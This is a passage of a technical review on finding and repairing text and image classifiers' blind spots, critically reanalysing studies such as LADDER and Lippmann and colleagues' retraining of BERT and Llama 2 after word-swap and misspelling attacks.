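In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs in which a classifier had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. Some sets came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the classifier's errors. For each set, the students described the kind of photograph they thought caused the errors. Johnson and colleagues then searched for other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the classifier's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 points below its accuracy for the object in general.

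The students wrote 180 hypotheses, and there were enough matching photographs to test 136 of them. Of these, 70 (51 per cent) were correct. The share was 35 per cent for random errors, 49 per cent for sets from PlaneSpot and 73 per cent for sets from Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

Hypotheses that fitted their photographs well were no more likely to be correct. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60 per cent were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms. An example from Plumb and colleagues explains how this can happen. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 per cent of photographs of zebras with people. An algorithm that looks for errors may return only the other 10 per cent. Anyone who sees only these photographs will conclude that the classifier fails on zebras with people,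 although it usually succeeds.

The students often disagreed as well. Three of them saw each set, and all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the sets from the two algorithms. They agreed, for instance, that one set showed broccoli on pizza. For 30 per cent of the sets, they gave three different explanations.

The figure of 35 per cent for random errors does not apply directly to the teacher model in Lippmann's method. An altered text differs from its original by a few words, which narrows the possible causes much more than 20 unrelated photographs do. But the teacher model faces an extreme form of the zebra problem, because it works from only one error. The result also weakens the case for judging hypotheses by how sensible they sound. Johnson and colleagues recommend testing hypotheses on new examples and looking for counterexamples.

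### LADDER: testing a language model's hypotheses before the repair

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, gave the explaining to a language model, GPT-4o, and tested each of its hypotheses on data before using it. Their classifiers label images, but GPT-4o works from text alone when it proposes causes. The method looks at one class at a time, such as photographs of waterbirds:

1. Convert the classifier's internal representation of each image into a form that can be compared with sentences. This uses CLIP, a model that places images and matching sentences close together.
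2. Average the results for the images the classifier gets right, and subtract the average for those it gets wrong.
3. Retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference from a collection of captions or radiology reports. They should describe features that the correctly labelled images have and the others lack.
4. Ask GPT-4o which attributes the classifier may depend on, and have it write five test sentences about each attribute.
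5. Score every image by its similarity to the test sentences, and treat images with low scores as lacking the attribute. The hypothesis passes if the error rate on these images exceeds the error rate for the whole class by at least 10 per cent.

For X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, GPT-4o proposed that the classifier depended on chest tubes. Doctors insert these tubes as treatment, so a classifier that relies on them will miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Judging by the similarity scores, the classifier was right on about 98 per cent of the patients with tubes and 31 per cent of those without.

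This test is less independent than it looks. Let *z*(*x*) be the converted representation of image *x*, and let *t* be the average representation of the five test sentences. The difference in step 2 is

Δ = mean of *z*(*x*) over correct images − mean of *z*(*x*) over wrong images,

and the score in step 5 is the dot product *z*(*x*) · *t*. The average score of the correct images therefore exceeds that of the wrong images by exactly Δ · *t*, if both steps use the same images. But GPT-4o bases its hypotheses on sentences retrieved because their product with Δ was high. If its test sentences resemble them, correct images will tend to score higher than wrong ones, whether or not the attribute had anything to do with the errors.

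The chest tube example suggests that this matters in practice. When Ghosh and colleagues used separate annotations to identify the patients without tubes, the same type of classifier was right on 60 per cent of them, rather than 31 per cent. The two figures may come from different parts of the data, but the score would be expected to give a lower figure if it partly selects for errors. The weakness is still real, and GPT-4o named it correctly.

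A variant of the method avoids the problem by using patient records. Ghosh and colleagues gave GPT-4o details such as age and type of scan for correctly diagnosed breast cancer patients, then tested its hypotheses against the recorded values. The classifier was 19.5 points more accurate for patients aged 70 and over than for younger ones.

Ghosh and colleagues evaluated the method on six datasets with documented biases. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, because the people who built the dataset pasted the birds onto chosen backgrounds. In MetaShift, cats tend to be indoors and dogs outdoors. Ghosh and colleagues report that the method found the known bias in every dataset, but this depends on how generously one reads the hypotheses. They list the three closest to the known bias in each case:

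| Images | Known bias | Closest hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| waterbirds | water | oceans and lakes; flying or sitting; cloudy skies |
| landbirds | land | in flight; on top of a tree; on a branch |
| cats | indoors | televisions; windows; beds |
| dogs | outdoors | in motion; on leashes; beaches |
| collapsed lungs | chest tubes | chest tubes; loculated pneumothorax (air trapped in pockets); size of the collapse |

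The descriptions name water and chest tubes explicitly. For cats, GPT-4o listed objects found indoors, from which a person could infer the setting. "A bird in flight" is a poor description of a land background. With a different classifier architecture, the closest hypotheses for waterbirds were swimming or flying, the weather, and objects such as boats or rocks, but none named water directly.

Whether an approximately correct hypothesis is good enough depends on how it is used to repair the classifier. Ghosh and colleagues use the scores to assemble a set of held-out images balanced between those with and without the attribute, instead of writing new examples, and then refit the classifier's last layer on that set. They repeat this for each hypothesis and, for each new image, use the version whose hypothesis matches it best. A hypothesis that names televisions and beds can work well here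 because those objects identify indoor photographs. A teacher model that wrote training examples from the same hypothesis might produce many examples with televisions and beds and too few of other rooms.

The repair worked well on the groups that the biases had harmed. Ghosh and colleagues identified these groups from annotations, so the weakness in the scoring does not affect these results. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as patients without chest tubes. It also includes DFR, an older method that refits the last layer similarly but needs people to label the biased attribute.

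| Dataset and task | Known bias | Original (%) | LADDER (%) | DFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, type of bird | background | 69.1 | 91.4 | 88.2 |
| CelebA, blond hair | gender | 62.2 | 88.9 | 87.1 |
| NIH, collapsed lung | chest tubes | 60.3 | 76.2 | 70.5 |
| RSNA, breast cancer | calcium deposits | 69.8 | 76.4 | 71.2 |
| VinDr, abnormal mammogram | calcium deposits | 45.6 | 82.5 | 68.1 |

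Average accuracy rose from 88 to 93 per cent on Waterbirds but fell from 94 to 90 per cent on CelebA. The gains show that the hypotheses led to useful groupings of the images, but not that each hypothesis was true, since the method combines many of them and a few good ones might account for most of the improvement.

GPT-4o may also have known some of these biases already. Waterbirds and CelebA are standard examples in research on this subject, so its training data probably included discussions of them. Ghosh and colleagues kept the names of the datasets and words such as "water" and "tube" out of their instructions, but captions that often mentioned seagulls and docks could still have been a strong hint.

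They also built a new dataset, which rules this out. They added a yellow box and a red box to photographs of birds. In 95 per cent of the training images of one class, the yellow box was to the left of the red one, and in the other class the positions were random. The classifier learned to rely on the boxes. GPT-4o proposed five causes, and the first, the relative position of the two boxes, was correct. The others were small birds, overlapping boxes, the position of the boxes relative to the bird, and birds on branches.

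This is the most direct evidence here that a language model can name the true cause of a classifier's errors, though the task was fairly easy. A captioning tool based on GPT-4o had described the boxes and their positions, so the cause was in the text GPT-4o was given. GPT-4o also had sentences based on many correct and incorrect images, whereas Lippmann's teacher model has one pair of texts. GPT-4o proposed four wrong causes along with the right one, so a method that trained on every hypothesis without testing it would have trained mostly on wrong ones, such as small birds and branches.

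### Revising hypotheses and testing them by intervention

More recent systems do more testing. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent proposes visual attributes that a model may depend on, runs experiments, and compares its conclusion with the model's actual behaviour. If they disagree, it revises the hypothesis and tries again. In LADDER, each hypothesis either passed or failed, and GPT-4o did not revise those that failed.

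*TRUE* (2026) describes a stricter test, designed for language models that solve reasoning problems. A language model summarises the likely causes of failure in a group of similar problems. The researchers add a suspected cause to problems that the solver got right, and remove or simplify it in problems that the solver got wrong. If the cause is real, adding it should produce errors and removing it should prevent them. This is better evidence than comparing two existing groups, which may differ in other ways. The test would suit text classifiers, because replacing a word in a message is much easier than removing a chest tube from an X-ray.

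Without such tests, a list of stated causes may mostly reflect the tool that produced it. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) applies an automatic labelling tool to 2,316 answers from twelve language models, whose accuracy ranged from below 1 per cent to 70 per cent. The most common failure label was "compositional collapse" for all twelve models, which the paper attributes mostly to the labelling tool. Lippmann's prompts could have a similar effect, since each one suggests semantics, syntax and specific words as possible causes. If many hypotheses then give an unusual word as the cause, the classifier may have trouble with unusual words, or the prompt may have led the teacher model to that answer.

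## The main retraining experiment on three text tasks

In their main experiment, Lippmann and colleagues trained classifiers on complete, ordinary datasets, so nobody knew in advance what caused the errors. To measure the repair, they counted the confident errors that a new attack produced after retraining. Retraining with hypotheses and texts from GPT-3.5 reduced that number by 23 per cent on average, while retraining on relabelled errors they had already found reduced it by 8 per cent.

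### Twelve settings, four versions of each classifier

The classifiers were BERT and Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta whose 7 billion parameters are about sixty times as many as BERT's. Each classifier learned three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), detecting paraphrases (MRPC) and matching sentences to questions (QNLI). Lippmann and colleagues then attacked each one with TextFooler, which swaps words, and separately with DeepWordBug, which alters letters. This gave twelve settings, one for each combination of classifier, task and attack tool.

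In each setting they compared four versions of the classifier:

- **Original:** trained only on the dataset's own training examples.
- **Relabelled:** the same, plus errors from the validation set with their correct labels.
- **Model-written:** the same training examples, plus new texts that GPT-3.5 wrote from its own hypotheses.
- **Human-written:** the same training examples, plus new texts that paid participants wrote from human hypotheses.

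The last three versions all received the same number of extra examples, equal to 2 per cent of the training set. This rules out the possibility that any small addition of data would have worked as well.

The team trained Llama with LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They went through the training data three times, instead of ten as for BERT. On MRPC, which has only 3,668 training examples, three passes give about 175 updates of the classifier.

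After retraining, the team attacked the test set again, using tools that probed the retrained classifier to choose new alterations. This is a demanding test because the classifier can't pass it by memorising the alterations that fooled the original version. But each count then covers a different set of altered texts. A lower count may mean that some errors are gone, or that the tool found other alterations that produce less confident errors. The team could have checked which by also running the retrained classifier on the texts that fooled the original.

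All the counts below come from attacked texts. Lippmann and colleagues say the study also addresses natural blind spots, but they give no count of confident errors on unaltered test texts.

### How many confident errors remained

| Task | Classifier | Tool | Original | Relabelled | Model-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | BERT | TextFooler | 952 | 911 | 851 | 418 |
| MRPC | BERT | DeepWordBug | 936 | 898 | 882 | 802 |
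| MRPC | Llama | TextFooler | 301 | 277 | 149 | 144 |
| MRPC | Llama | DeepWordBug | 293 | 268 | 164 | 140 |
| IMDB | BERT | TextFooler | 1,882 | 1,732 | 1,241 | 1,518 |
| IMDB | BERT | DeepWordBug | 1,682 | 1,621 | 1,448 | 1,412 |
| IMDB | Llama | TextFooler | 892 | 781 | 604 | 658 |
| IMDB | Llama | DeepWordBug | 810 | 742 | 689 | 702 |
| QNLI | BERT | TextFooler | 1,923 | 1,796 | 1,536 | 2,028 |
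| QNLI | BERT | DeepWordBug | 2,597 | 1,907 | 1,746 | 2,325 |
| QNLI | Llama | TextFooler | 879 | 856 | 741 | 857 |
| QNLI | Llama | DeepWordBug | 952 | 929 | 890 | 924 |

Model-written texts left fewer confident errors than relabelling in all twelve settings, and human-written texts did so in nine. The three exceptions were all on QNLI, and in one of them the difference was a single error.

The average fall was 23.43 per cent with model-written texts, 21.68 per cent with human-written texts and 7.96 per cent with relabelling. The introduction by Lippmann and colleagues instead gives 22.37 per cent for model-written and 15.78 per cent for human-written texts, and averages the two to report an overall reduction of 19.08 per cent. The counts support the higher figures, which are in the results section. The lower ones come from an earlier version of the paper, in which they seem to have added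 up the errors across settings before taking percentages. Doing that with the counts above gives about 22.4 and 15.4 per cent. This method changes the figure for GPT-3.5 only slightly but lowers the one for human participants by about six points, because they did badly on QNLI with BERT, where there were the most errors.

One result also raises the human average considerably. For BERT on MRPC under TextFooler, human-written texts cut the count from 952 to 418, a fall of 56 per cent and the largest in the study. Without this setting, the human average drops to 18.6 per cent, while the average for GPT-3.5 rises slightly to 24.6 per cent.

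The average fall also varied a good deal by task:

| Task | Examples added | Relabelled | Model-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 73 | 6% | 28% | 44% |
| IMDB | 500 | 8% | 24% | 19% |
| QNLI | 2,095 | 10% | 19% | 3% |

Lippmann and colleagues argue that the method should scale to large datasets, because 2 per cent of extra data was enough to help. But the synthetic examples helped least on the largest dataset, QNLI. Adding 73 new sentence pairs cut Llama's confident errors on MRPC roughly in half, while adding 2,095 new texts cut its errors on QNLI by 7 to 16 per cent. Three datasets are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in much more than size.

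Switching from BERT to Llama reduced confident errors more than any of the repairs did. The original Llama made 52 to 69 per cent fewer than the original BERT, and BERT still made more after each repair than the original Llama did. On IMDB and QNLI, Lippmann and colleagues counted at least twice as many confident errors from BERT as from Llama. They nonetheless cite the two classifiers' similar accuracy on those tasks as a reason to prefer small models for text classification.

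### Fewer errors, or less confident ones

The count can fall because the tool flips fewer predictions, or because it flips just as many at lower confidence. The two can be separated using accuracy under attack, which is the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the tool has tried to fool it. Let *n* be the number of test texts, *A* the accuracy on unaltered texts and *A*′ the accuracy under attack. The number of flipped predictions is then

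*F* = *n*(*A* − *A*′).

If *U* is the number of confident errors, *U*/*F* is the share of flipped predictions that reach the confidence threshold of 0.65. This assumes that the team attacked the whole test set and counted only flipped predictions.

Retraining with model-written texts barely changed BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler attack, which went from 10.18 to 10.44 per cent. The attack flipped about 10,600 of the 12,500 reviews both before and after retraining, but the number of confident errors fell by about a third, from 1,882 to 1,241.

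The table shows the same calculation for all twelve settings, comparing the original classifier with the one retrained on model-written texts.

| Task | Classifier | Tool | Flips before | Flips after | Confident share before | Confident share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | BERT | TextFooler | 1,252 | 1,107 | 76% | 77% |
| MRPC | BERT | DeepWordBug | 1,287 | 1,182 | 73% | 75% |
| MRPC | Llama | TextFooler | 1,328 | 1,234 | 23% | 12% |
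| MRPC | Llama | DeepWordBug | 1,282 | 1,293 | 23% | 13% |
| IMDB | BERT | TextFooler | 10,583 | 10,620 | 18% | 12% |
| IMDB | BERT | DeepWordBug | 10,733 | 9,248 | 16% | 16% |
| IMDB | Llama | TextFooler | 9,279 | 9,593 | 10% | 6% |
| IMDB | Llama | DeepWordBug | 9,194 | 9,351 | 9% | 7% |
| QNLI | BERT | TextFooler | 4,423 | 4,241 | 43% | 36% |
| QNLI | BERT | DeepWordBug | 4,462 | 4,342 | 58% | 40% |
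| QNLI | Llama | TextFooler | 4,231 | 4,058 | 21% | 18% |
| QNLI | Llama | DeepWordBug | 4,312 | 4,324 | 22% | 21% |

In three settings (BERT on MRPC with either tool and BERT on IMDB under DeepWordBug), the model made fewer errors after retraining, and the share of errors made with confidence hardly changed. In the other nine, most or all of the drop in confident errors came from lower confidence. For Llama, the tools flipped slightly more predictions after retraining in four of the six settings, but the number of confident errors fell in all six.

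This pattern probably arises because the tools change one word at a time and stop once the label flips. In a long film review, each change may move the classifier's probability for the correct label only a little, for example from 0.62 to 0.45. The wrong label then has a probability of 0.55, which is too low to count as confident. In a short sentence pair, one change may lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.20, leaving the wrong label with 0.80. That would explain why about three quarters of BERT's flips on MRPC were confident, compared with less than a fifth on IMDB. It would also mean that the count of confident flips partly measures how much the last word change moved the probability. An attacker who wanted a confident error could keep changing words after the label had flipped.

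The smaller steps still matter, because the attacks became harder. To flip BERT's label on an IMDB review, TextFooler changed 4.6 per cent of the words before retraining and 7.6 per cent afterwards, or about 11 and 18 words. The share of changed words rose for BERT in all six settings, but for Llama in only three. There is therefore reasonable evidence that the model-written texts made BERT harder to fool, but little evidence that they did the same for Llama.

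Heavier alterations may also make the method look a little worse than it is. DeepWordBug altered about 30 words in an IMDB review, or 13 per cent, when attacking the classifier retrained with human-written texts, compared with 15 words when attacking the original BERT. A review with 30 scrambled words may no longer clearly have its original label, in which case a flipped prediction should not count as an error. The team found no changed labels in the 100 altered texts they read, but they don't say which version of the classifier the texts were altered to fool.

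Lower confidence in wrong answers is useful if someone reviews the doubtful cases. For BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, a reviewer who checked every prediction with confidence below 0.65 would have seen 82 per cent of the flipped predictions before retraining and 88 per cent afterwards. The reviewer would also have to read any correct predictions below 0.65, but that number is unknown because Lippmann and colleagues do not report confidence on correct predictions.

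The same gap weakens their claim that retraining improves calibration. They base it on charts of confidence for the successful perturbations, which show fewer predictions above 0.9 after retraining. But every prediction in those charts is wrong, so lower confidence always looks like an improvement. Calibration also depends on the correct predictions, and a classifier that became less confident on every text could end up underconfident on ordinary ones.

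Some attack success rates in the appendix are inconsistent with the reported accuracies. The success rate is usually calculated as (*A* − *A*′)/*A*, where *A* is the accuracy before the attack and *A*′ is the accuracy under attack. For the original BERT on IMDB under DeepWordBug, this gives (95.40 − 9.54)/95.40, or 90 per cent. The printed rate is 59.41 per cent, which would imply an accuracy under attack of about 39 per cent instead of 9.54. In five of the twelve settings, one statistic implies that retraining with model-written texts made the attacks easier, while the other implies that it made them harder.

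The finding about confidence holds whichever statistic is right. For BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, the printed success rate rose from 88 to 93 per cent, which isn't evidence of fewer errors either. For Llama, the rate changed by less than five points in every setting, far too little to explain why confident errors fell by up to half.

### The small cost in accuracy

Lippmann and colleagues report that accuracy on unaltered texts stayed within one point of the original, and they conclude that accuracy does not decrease. The changes are small, but accuracy was lower after retraining in 22 of the 24 comparisons with synthetic examples, by about half a point on average. (One of the 22 may be a misprint. For BERT on IMDB under DeepWordBug, the main results give 94.41 per cent after retraining with model-written texts, but the appendix gives 95.41, which would mean no loss.) Relabelling lowered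 accuracy by a similar amount on average and produced the largest single drop, from 89.88 to 88.24 per cent on QNLI.

A half-point drop in accuracy can matter because the gain from the method is sometimes just as small. With human-written texts, Llama made 28 fewer confident errors on QNLI under DeepWordBug, but its accuracy on the unaltered questions fell by 0.99 points, or about 54 more errors on the same 5,463 test items. Some of these would be low-confidence errors, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Still, anyone who expects mostly ordinary questions and few attacks would probably prefer the original classifier here.

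### People and GPT-3.5 as authors

For the human-written condition, Lippmann and colleagues recruited 168 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They paid $12 an hour and spent $1,072 in total, about 23 times the $46 it cost to generate an equivalent number of hypotheses and texts with GPT-3.5. Using GPT-3.5 was also much faster.

The budget for human participants looks too small to have paid for a separate set of texts for each tool and classifier. For the three tasks together, participants had to write 2,668 new texts and as many hypotheses, or more than 5,300 answers. At $12 an hour, $1,072 pays for at most 89 hours, which leaves about a minute per answer, including reading the instructions and a film review. Separate sets would have taken up to four times as much work. In the first preprint, which tested only BERT, Lippmann and colleagues report the same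 number of participants and the same two costs. They probably collected the texts once, from BERT's errors, and reused them for Llama.

If so, the participants were explaining another classifier's mistakes, yet the human-written texts still cut Llama's confident errors on MRPC by 52 per cent under both tools. The two classifiers may share some weaknesses, since they learned from the same training examples. But it would be hard to attribute the improvement to an accurate diagnosis of Llama's weaknesses.

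The instructions also gave people an advantage, though some of the wording was misleading. In one of the two worked examples that only people received, "narrative" replaces "story", and in the other, "loved" becomes "looved". The sample answers give the swapped synonym and the misspelling as the causes. TextFooler and DeepWordBug make exactly these kinds of change, so participants knew in advance what a good answer might look like. But the example in the film-review survey refers to a wrong "True or False" label for "semantic similarity", which is wording for the paraphrase task.

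People sometimes stayed closer to the likely source of the error than GPT-3.5 did. When "thoughtless" replaced "haphazard" in a review, one participant suggested that haphazard work can be intentional, whereas "thoughtless" implies an unwillingness to try. The resulting text uses both words to complain about careless scenes. A human-written exploration hypothesis was that swapping "bad" for "evil" could also cause an error, and the resulting review calls a film's computer effects "straight up evil". This is a plausible new case of the same problem and more useful than GPT-3.5's guess about the word "hypocrite".

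Lippmann and colleagues make a similar point, citing the participant who recognised a Bible reference when "June 15" became "John 15". They argue that such rare insights can greatly reduce confident errors, and that people therefore have greater potential than language models. The experiment can't confirm this because the team trained on all the human-written texts at once and never measured the effect of a single one.

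They also conclude that people do better on tasks that resemble everyday life, such as judging a film review or recognising a paraphrase. The results support this for MRPC, where people beat GPT-3.5 in all four settings, but not for IMDB, where they won only one of four. Even the MRPC result depends on the measure, because GPT-3.5's texts left the classifier with higher accuracy under attack in all four settings. The record fall from 952 to 418 came mostly from lower confidence, since the number of flips fell by only 5 per cent. With human-written texts, the share of confident flips for BERT dropped from 76 to 35 per cent under TextFooler, but only from 73 to 66 per cent under DeepWordBug. It is hard to see why the same kind of text would affect the two attacks so differently, and a repeated run might well have given a less extreme result.

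Human authors clearly failed on QNLI. With BERT and TextFooler, confident errors rose 5.46 per cent, from 1,923 to 2,028, the only increase in the study. Lippmann and colleagues read the answers and found that several participants had not fully understood the task. These answers passed the quality checks because the participants were making an honest effort.

Wrong labels from confused participants may partly explain the increase in confident errors, but the figures don't fit this explanation well. Accuracy under attack rose from 8.91 to 14.89 per cent, so the classifier made fewer errors under attack, and confident errors increased because its wrong predictions became more confident. Contradictory labels would be expected to lower confidence. The human-written texts also didn't hurt ordinary accuracy more than the model-written ones did in this setting.

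Some of the human participants may have used ChatGPT to write their texts. Lippmann and colleagues suspected this in the first preprint, citing research by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West on how widely crowdworkers use language models for writing tasks, but the conference paper doesn't repeat the suspicion. If they were right, the experiment partly compared GPT-3.5 with a similar model, which would tend to hide any real difference between GPT-3.5 and human writers.

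The participants were untrained, worked quickly and sometimes misunderstood the task, so the study provides little evidence of how well people could do this work. Testing a few linguists with an hour for each blind spot would be a very different comparison. But the case for paying crowdworkers is weak, because they cost 23 times as much and did no better on average.

### One run of each condition

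Lippmann and colleagues report one number per condition, with no repeated runs and no error bars. They call several reductions significant but report no statistical test. These omissions matter because training twice on identical data can produce different classifiers, depending on the random order of the examples and the random starting values of the final layer.

The published accuracies give a rough idea of how large such differences may be. Accuracy on unaltered texts cannot depend on which tool the team uses later, so the original classifier should have the same accuracy in both columns. It does for BERT on MRPC and QNLI. But the original BERT has 94.84 per cent on IMDB in one column and 95.40 in the other, and the original Llama has 90.08 and 90.72 per cent on QNLI. The most likely explanation is that the team trained these classifiers more than once, in which case chance alone can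 change accuracy by about as much as the average change after retraining.

The counts of confident errors can't be compared in this way. They probably vary more, because they depend on confidence as well as on the label. The training settings may add to the variation. For BERT, the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the classifier, was 2 × 10⁻⁴, and training made ten passes through the data. Devlin and colleagues, who introduced BERT, recommended a rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ and two to four passes.

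Some of the differences are small enough to be noise. For BERT on MRPC under DeepWordBug, model-written texts left 882 confident errors and relabelling left 898, a gap that could easily disappear in a second run. But GPT-3.5 came out ahead of relabelling in all twelve settings, which is much less likely to be due to chance alone. If each setting were an independent coin toss, the probability would be 1 in 4,096. The true probability is higher because the settings share datasets, original training examples and probably some of the synthetic texts. Even so, the advantage over relabelling is the most solid result of the experiment.

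### What could explain the advantage over relabelling

Relabelled errors differ from model-written texts in several ways. They are altered copies of existing texts, full of odd synonyms or misspellings. GPT-3.5's texts are fluent and new, and they come from a larger model trained on far more text than is in either the training set or BERT's original training data. They are also written to fit a hypothesis about the classifier's blind spots. Any of these differences could account for the better results.

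The most important missing control is therefore an equal number of texts that GPT-3.5 writes for the same task without a hypothesis. For MRPC, GPT-3.5 would write 73 new labeled sentence pairs from a prompt that doesn't mention errors. If these helped as much, the hypotheses would be unnecessary, and the procedure would be an indirect way of passing some of the larger model's knowledge to a smaller one.

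The Llama results on MRPC give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Texts from people and from GPT-3.5 reduced confident errors by similar amounts, to 144 and 149 under TextFooler, although they were based on different hypotheses. Relabelling the same number of errors left 277. We would expect these results if fresh, well-formed examples accounted for most of the reduction, but also if both people and GPT-3.5 had found the real causes. Without the control, we can't tell which explanation is right.

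The team also never tested the two kinds of hypothesis separately. The exploration hypothesis is meant to reach blind spots that nobody has found, which is the main advantage Lippmann and colleagues claim over relabelling. To test this, they could have trained one classifier only on texts from explanations of known errors and another only on the same number of texts from exploration hypotheses. If the exploration texts contributed nothing, the claim about undiscovered blind spots would lose its support.

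An easier test would have used data the team already had. Lippmann and colleagues appear to have used the same tool to collect the errors and to attack the retrained classifier. They could have taken the classifier trained on texts written from TextFooler's word swaps and attacked it with DeepWordBug, whose misspellings had not been used in its training. An improvement there would be much better evidence that the method reaches new blind spots. Instead, they conclude that the method does not depend on the type of attack because the results are similar for both tools. The averages give some support to this, with falls of 27 per cent under TextFooler and 20 per cent under DeepWordBug for model-written texts. But they only show that the method works for each tool when that tool is used both to collect the errors and to run the test.

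Because so much of the improvement came from lower confidence, the method should also compete with ways of lowering confidence directly. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident classifiers, divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The label never changes, only the confidence. With two labels and a constant of 2, a confidence of 0.775 becomes 0.65, because

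ln(0.775/0.225) ÷ 2 ≈ ln(0.65/0.35).

Every error with a confidence between 0.65 and 0.775 would then drop out of the count without any new text or retraining, but the classifier would be no better at telling positive reviews from negative ones. In practice, one chooses the constant on the validation set so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. If this removed as many confident errors as the synthetic examples did, there would be little reason to generate examples and retrain in the nine settings where confidence accounts for most of the fall in these errors.

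Relabelled errors also differ from ordinary new data, so a further control could have added 2 per cent of real, correctly labelled texts chosen at random. In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation*, Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic examples with an equal amount of additional real data for models that handle both images and text. They report that the synthetic examples can do better.

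Lippmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. They offer the experiment with deleted reviews as further support, but it also lacked a control without hypotheses. They warn that language model outputs come with no guarantees and may be biased, and they suggest keeping people involved in sensitive uses such as suicide prevention.

All three language models in the study were old by 2026. BERT dates from 2018, Llama 2 from July 2023, and the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo named in the preprint from November 2023. A current teacher model would probably make fewer labelling mistakes and might well have recognised "John 15". It would also write better texts without any hypothesis, so a repeat with newer models would need the missing control even more.

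## Comparing ways to choose the errors and generate the examples

Lippmann and colleagues chose their errors at random, ran the procedure only once and did not test the new texts on the classifier before training. Other researchers have varied these steps, and some have dropped the written hypothesis.

### Choosing errors by data value

Chen expected that choosing errors deliberately would work better than choosing them at random, and chose them by data value, which is how much a training example improves a model's performance on a separate validation set. Chen reasoned that high-value examples may come from parts of the data that the training set covers poorly, where blind spots also tend to form.

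The most direct way to measure an example's value is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. For IMDB, that would mean retraining 25,000 times, and leaving out a single review would probably change too little to measure. Chen instead adapted a reinforcement learning method by Yoon, Arik and Pfister, in which one model learns by trial and error which examples to give another:

1. An estimator gives every training example a selection probability between 0 and 1, and uses these probabilities to draw a batch.
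2. A small classifier trains on the batch.
3. If the small classifier's loss on the validation set is lower than its recent average, the estimator becomes more likely to select such examples again. If the loss is higher, it becomes less likely to.
4. After 2,000 rounds, the selection probabilities are the data values.

The small classifier was a logistic regression model that used BERT's numerical representation of each text, because retraining BERT 2,000 times would have taken too long. The values therefore reflect what helps this simpler model, which may not be what helps BERT.

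To check the values, Chen removed training examples in order of value. Removing the most valuable ones should soon lower accuracy, while removing the least valuable should do little harm. This happened on IMDB, MRPC and an additional spam dataset. On QNLI, it made no difference which examples Chen removed, so the values were uninformative and Chen left QNLI out of the results.

Chen also used the values to weight the examples when retraining the classifier. With *N* training examples, the weighted loss is

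*L* = (1/*N*) Σ *v*ᵢ*ℓ*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is the value of example *i* and *ℓ*ᵢ is the classifier's ordinary loss on it. Here is a calculation with three invented examples:

| Example | Value | Loss | Value × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.28 |

The average loss is 3.6/3 = 1.2 without weighting and 0.72/3 = 0.24 with it. Example C has about the same loss as the message in which "dejected" replaced "sad", where the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.06. C contributes 78 per cent of the total loss without weighting and 39 per cent with it. This reduction is useful if C is mislabelled, but if C has the right label and comes from a blind spot, weighting weakens the correction that the classifier needs.

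### Random errors against high-value errors

Chen compared classifiers retrained with no new texts, with texts based on random errors, and with texts based on errors from high-value examples, each with and without weighting. Chen then used DeepWordBug to attack the test set. For spam, Chen trained the classifier on emails, tested it on phone text messages, and used only errors from high-value examples.

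| Errors behind the new texts | Weighted | IMDB accuracy (%) | IMDB UUs | MRPC accuracy (%) | MRPC UUs | Spam accuracy (%) | Spam UUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no new texts | no | 92.2 | 10,024 | 81.0 | 387 | 37.1 | 1,684 |
| no new texts | yes | 92.1 | 9,902 | 69.9 | 337 | 34.3 | 1,425 |
| random | no | 92.3 | 9,978 | 81.7 | 371 | – | – |
| random | yes | 92.3 | 9,851 | 81.5 | 387 | – | – |
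| high-value | no | 92.2 | 10,404 | 81.5 | 421 | 34.2 | 1,509 |
| high-value | yes | 92.2 | 9,906 | 67.4 | 313 | 32.2 | 1,446 |

Without weighting, random errors gave better results than high-value errors on both IMDB and MRPC, contrary to what Chen had expected. Training on texts based on high-value errors left the classifier with more confident errors than before. On IMDB, the attack flipped 18,529 predictions, up from 17,385, so the classifier had become easier to fool.

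Chen suggests that the high-value errors may have concentrated on one blind spot, while the random ones were more varied. High values may also have gone to the wrong examples. The estimator's reward is computed on a validation set of mostly ordinary reviews, so the estimator may favour those over the rare ones Chen wanted to find.

The texts being compared may also differ in more than how the errors were chosen. Chen did not test random errors on the spam dataset because Lippmann and colleagues had not used that dataset. This suggests that Chen took the texts based on random errors from their study and generated only the others. If so, the two sets of texts came from different teacher models, and one was based on errors on validation texts and the other on errors on training texts.

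A selection rule that favours variety would be a good test of Chen's explanation. The thesis describes one by Bansal and Weld, but Chen did not try it. Bansal and Weld score a set of discovered errors by how well it covers the test data. For each test item, they multiply the classifier's confidence by the item's similarity to the nearest discovered error, and add up the results. A second error much like the first adds almost nothing to this score, while an error in a new region can add a lot.

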